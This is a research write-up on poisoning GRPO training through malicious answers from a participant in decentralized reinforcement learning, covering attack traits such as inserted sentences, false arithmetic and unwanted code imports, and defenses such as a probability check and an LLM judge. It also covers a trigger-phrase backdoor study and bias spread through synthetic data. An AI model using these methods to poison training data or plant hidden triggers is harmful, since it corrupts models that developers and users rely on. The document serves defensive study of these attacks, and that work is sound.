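*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2026) reports the main experiment on poisoned answers. Participants exchange answers as text, and each one scores them locally and updates its own copy of the model. In "horizontal" training, everyone answers the same prompts, so each group mixes answers from all participants. Horizontal training is thus Mixed-Policy GRPO with a demonstrator who may be hostile. In "vertical" training, each participant picks prompts and writes the whole group of answers for each one.

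One of the four participants was malicious, so 25% of the answers came from the attacker. The models were 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, trained on grade-school math problems and on math problems solved with code. Each batch had 32 prompts with 12 answers each, so in horizontal training each group contained three poisoned answers.

The participants made one update per batch and used the model's current probability of each answer as the denominator of the importance ratio, so neither the ratio nor clipping reduced the weight of the poisoned answers.

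| Unwanted trait | Effect on the honest participants' models |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant inserted sentence | Appeared in almost 100% of answers within 40 iterations |
| False arithmetic, with 2 and 2 making 5 | About 90% |
| Use of an unwanted code library | Over 50% |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled |

These are averages over five random seeds. The rates for false arithmetic and unwanted code understate the damage. They exclude cases where the models wrote that 2 and 2 make 3, which sometimes happened, and programs that imported the unwanted library without calling it, although importing a library is enough to run code inside it. The honest models' accuracy fell sharply on held-out questions that require adding or multiplying 2 and 2.

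The inserted sentence probably spread so fast because it was the same in every poisoned answer. Each batch contained 96 of these answers to 32 different problems. The solutions differed, but all 96 trained the model to produce the same sentence.

Blagoev and colleagues also tested attacks without giving participants the answer key. The attacker used the model's most common answer as a guess at the correct one, and these attacks worked about as well as they did with the key.

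### How much poison a group needs

In an appendix, Blagoev and colleagues ask what share of poisoned answers has the most effect. They assume that all poisoned answers pass and all honest ones fail, then multiply the advantage of a poisoned answer by the poisoned share of the group. With $c$ poisoned answers among $G$, this gives

$$\frac cG\sqrt{\frac{G-c}{c}}=\frac{\sqrt{c\,(G-c)}}{G}$$

This is the total push from earlier divided by the group size, so it peaks at 0.5 when half the group is poisoned. At a poisoned share of one quarter, as in the main experiment, the push is 0.43, or 87% of the maximum. At one fifth it is 80% of the maximum, which supports the appendix's conclusion that a fifth is enough for a strong effect. With one poisoned answer in 12, it is still 55%.

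In the experiments, horizontal attacks failed when the malicious share was very low, but the vertical attack lost little of its effect. The formula leaves out this difference. In a horizontal group, honest successes raise the baseline and shrink the poisoned answers' advantage, whereas in a vertical group the attacker writes every answer, including the ones that set the baseline.

If a centralized developer puts one demonstration in each group of eight, the setup is close to the horizontal case. If every demonstration carries the trait and none of the policy's own samples succeed, the push is 2.65/8 = 0.33, about three quarters of the push in the main experiment.

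Usually only part of a pool would be poisoned. In this simple model, if a tenth of the demonstrations carry a trait unrelated to correctness, the push toward that trait starts at a tenth of the size it would have if all of them did. The push stops once the policy shows the trait in a tenth of its own samples, because $z_D-z_\pi$ is then zero.

That limit applies separately to each kind of prompt. A trait can be rare in the whole pool but appear in every demonstration for one kind of question, and the policy can learn it completely for those questions. False arithmetic is one such trait, because it can appear only in problems that combine 2 and 2.

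### When the push fades

Suppose three of 12 answers are poisoned and all three pass. If none of the nine honest answers pass, each poisoned answer has an advantage of 1.73. If all nine pass, the advantage is zero. Poisoned answers have no average advantage over honest ones when both pass at the same rate.

The next table shows how much this slows the spread of a trait that depends on one token, has no effect on correctness, and starts at a probability of 0.1%. Advantages are divided by the standard deviation, as in the experiment, and the step size is 1.

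| Policy's success rate | Average advantage of a poisoned answer | Updates to bring the trait to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.73 | 9 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 20 |
| 90% | 0.23 | 70 |
| 99% | 0.03 | about 590 |

A model that has nearly mastered the task is therefore much harder to poison than a beginner. The results for larger models were mostly consistent with this. Most of the attacks took longer to succeed on 3-billion-parameter models, which solve more problems from the start, though these attacks still passed 50% after about 20 iterations. The exception was answer length, which grew more in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

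When poisoned answers fail, training makes the trait less common. If the three poisoned answers fail and all nine honest ones succeed, each poisoned answer gets an advantage of −1.73. The negative advantage also discourages any good habits in those answers.

### When the trait stays

The fading of the push does not remove a trait that the policy has already learned. Suppose the attacker leaves and training continues on the policy's own samples. If the trait appears with frequency $t$, and answers with and without it succeed at rates $q_1$ and $q_0$, the push before any division by the standard deviation is

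$$t\,(1-t)\,(q_1-q_0)$$

An irrelevant sentence does not change the success rate, so on average the policy gradient neither raises nor lowers its frequency. The frequency can still drift by chance. Lochab and colleagues point out that the number of times a given solution appears among $K$ samples follows a binomial distribution. A trait with a frequency of 50% appears in six of 12 answers on average, but four or eight is common, and the answers that contain it may happen to score better or worse than the rest.

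A trait that appears in every answer cannot decline this way, even if the developer starts penalizing it, because the group contains no trait-free answer to reinforce. When 99% of answers have the trait, only 11% of groups of 12 contain a trait-free answer.

False arithmetic should be easier to remove. In one example, an honest participant's model wrote that 2 + 2 = 5, carried the 5 into the next step and got the final answer wrong. The attacker's versions of this error continued with the correct number, so they passed the checker. Once the attacker's versions stopped arriving, $q_1$ would be lower than $q_0$ and training would discourage the false arithmetic. The reported runs kept the attacker in place for all 100 iterations, so this prediction is untested.

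There is also evidence that a trait can persist after it stops appearing in tests. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that it complied with harmful requests when a trigger phrase appeared. They then trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With clean pairs, compliance fell to zero even when 4% of the refusal examples had been poisoned. But when they poisoned 0.5% of those examples and 1% of the pairs, the model complied with every triggered request, compared with 92.8% when they poisoned only the pairs, at 1.5%. The difference is modest and none of these runs used GRPO, but it gives developers reason to distrust a clean test result after a poisoned training stage.

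### The KL penalty as a defense

Blagoev and colleagues repeated the inserted-sentence attack with a penalty for moving away from the original model, using weights of 0.01 and 0.1. The penalty gave minimal protection, even though the original model would never write the inserted sentence. It also slowed learning when nobody was attacking.

The usual form of the penalty explains why. In the estimator from *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty changes a token's coefficient from $A$ to

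$$A+\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right)$$

The penalty subtracts at most $\beta$ from the coefficient of the inserted sentence's tokens, however far the policy has moved toward that sentence, so a weight of 0.1 has little effect against an advantage of 1.73. The penalty also gives extra weight to ordinary openings that have become rare, but this effect becomes strong only once the inserted sentence appears in most answers. In the one-token model, if half of the policy's own answers succeed, the sentence would settle at about 96% of answers with the smaller weight and 70% with the larger one.

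### A probability check and a judge

Blagoev and colleagues propose two defenses. The first works when all participants hold identical models. Each participant runs incoming answers through its own model and rejects any answer containing a token that is not among the 50 most likely at its position. Honest participants sample only from those 50. The check takes a single pass through the model.

The check stopped the inserted sentence and the unwanted code, but not the false arithmetic, because "5" is among the 50 most likely continuations of "2 + 2 =". *Hail to the Thief*, a blog post by Gensyn, where two of the researchers work, reports that the check caught only about 20% of these answers. The check tests a token's rank, which can be in the top 50 even when its probability is very small.

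The second defense uses a separate language model as a judge. The judge reads each answer, writes a criticism, and then accepts or rejects the answer. Rejected answers get a reward of zero. The table shows how often four versions of the judge accepted each kind of answer.

| Judge | False arithmetic | Inserted sentence | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
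| 14 billion, no written criticism | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The 14-billion-parameter judge stopped the inserted sentence in training, but false arithmetic still spread for about 50 iterations before the honest models unlearned it. One likely reason is that this attack used vertical training. A false answer that the judge accepted was compared only with the attacker's other answers, so it got a large advantage. The honest models' own false sums were compared with their correct ones and got no reward from the judge.

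The accounts disagree about whether the judge worked on code. According to the paper, it completely prevented the unwanted-code attack, but Gensyn writes that the researchers did not succeed in using it on code.

The judge's mistakes are a problem for a developer who wants demonstrations. The judge that was best at catching poison also rejected a quarter of the honest solutions in this test, which came straight from the training dataset and so are the kind of text a curated pool would contain. Because a rejected solution gets a reward of zero, training can push the policy away from a correct answer. Removing rejected answers before computing advantages would avoid this, but training would then no longer push the policy away from the poison.

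The model being trained cannot replace the judge. When Blagoev and colleagues tried this, the models ended up accepting everything, because the reward depended only on the answers and no training signal favored rejecting a poisoned answer that scored well.

A judge can also reject only the problems it can detect. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmless-looking creative writing from a model whose instructions contained a prejudice against Muslims. The trained model's score for that bias rose from 2.4 to 42.7 after one pass through the data, and to 48.8 after six. Training on neutral writing left the score near zero. The experiment used plain imitation, and it is unknown whether such a bias would spread through group-relative advantages.

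Neither defense stops needlessly long answers. The attacker chose the longest correct answers from many that the trained model had written, so every token passed the probability check and the judge found nothing false or irrelevant. The bias came entirely from the selection. Each round of training made typical answers longer, which gave the attacker longer ones to choose from. A limit on length would contain the damage, but the right limit depends on the task, and a strict one also cuts off the long solutions that some hard problems need.

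In a stricter version of the probability check, participants would publish their random seeds and use software that gives identical results on every machine, so that others could reproduce each answer exactly. Blagoev and colleagues suggest this but did not build it. It would prove that an answer came from the model, but it would prove that the answer was the first one sampled only if someone other than the contributor assigned the seeds.

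### Rejecting poison and rejecting novelty

Both versions of the probability check accept only text that the policy could have written. This is reasonable when participants are supposed to run the same model, but if the pool is meant to teach unfamiliar solutions, either version would reject them.

Even a lenient check, which rejects a demonstration if any token falls outside the policy's top 50, rejects most long demonstrations. If each token of an honest expert's solution has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling outside the top 50, a 1,000-token solution passes 37% of the time. At 1 in 100, almost none pass. The tokens that cause rejection are likely to include the unfamiliar steps the developer wanted to teach.

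Importance ratios create a milder form of the same dilemma. They reduce the weight of an unlikely token, and LUFFY's shaping partly restores it, whether the token begins a new proof technique or an irrelevant slogan. A rule based only on the policy's probabilities cannot distinguish between these cases.

Methods that encourage rare solutions could also reinforce poisoned demonstrations. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO under-reinforces correct proofs that the model is unlikely to generate, and that adding a bonus for these proofs reversed the pattern. Making more updates per batch also helped reinforce them. The model generated all of those proofs itself. In a group that includes outside answers, a poisoned answer is usually both unlikely and correct, so the same bonus would reward it too.

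A developer needs information beyond probability to tell a new proof technique from an inserted sentence. Repetition across prompts can help, because an inserted sentence appears in every answer from one contributor, while a new proof technique appears only where it is useful. The developer can look for features that are common in one contributor's answers and rare everywhere else, although an honest contributor with a distinctive style would also stand out.

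Rewording demonstrations, as Echo-GRPO does, might remove an irrelevant sentence and keep the reasoning. It would be less effective against false arithmetic, because a wrong number such as "5" is already plausible under the model. Nobody appears to have tested rewording against poisoned demonstrations.

Gensyn proposes rewarding individual tokens, so that training could penalize an inserted phrase and still reinforce the solution around it. Blagoev and colleagues consider this impractical because it requires a model that already performs the task well enough to judge every token. A developer with such a model could use it to write the demonstrations and would have little need for an untrusted pool.
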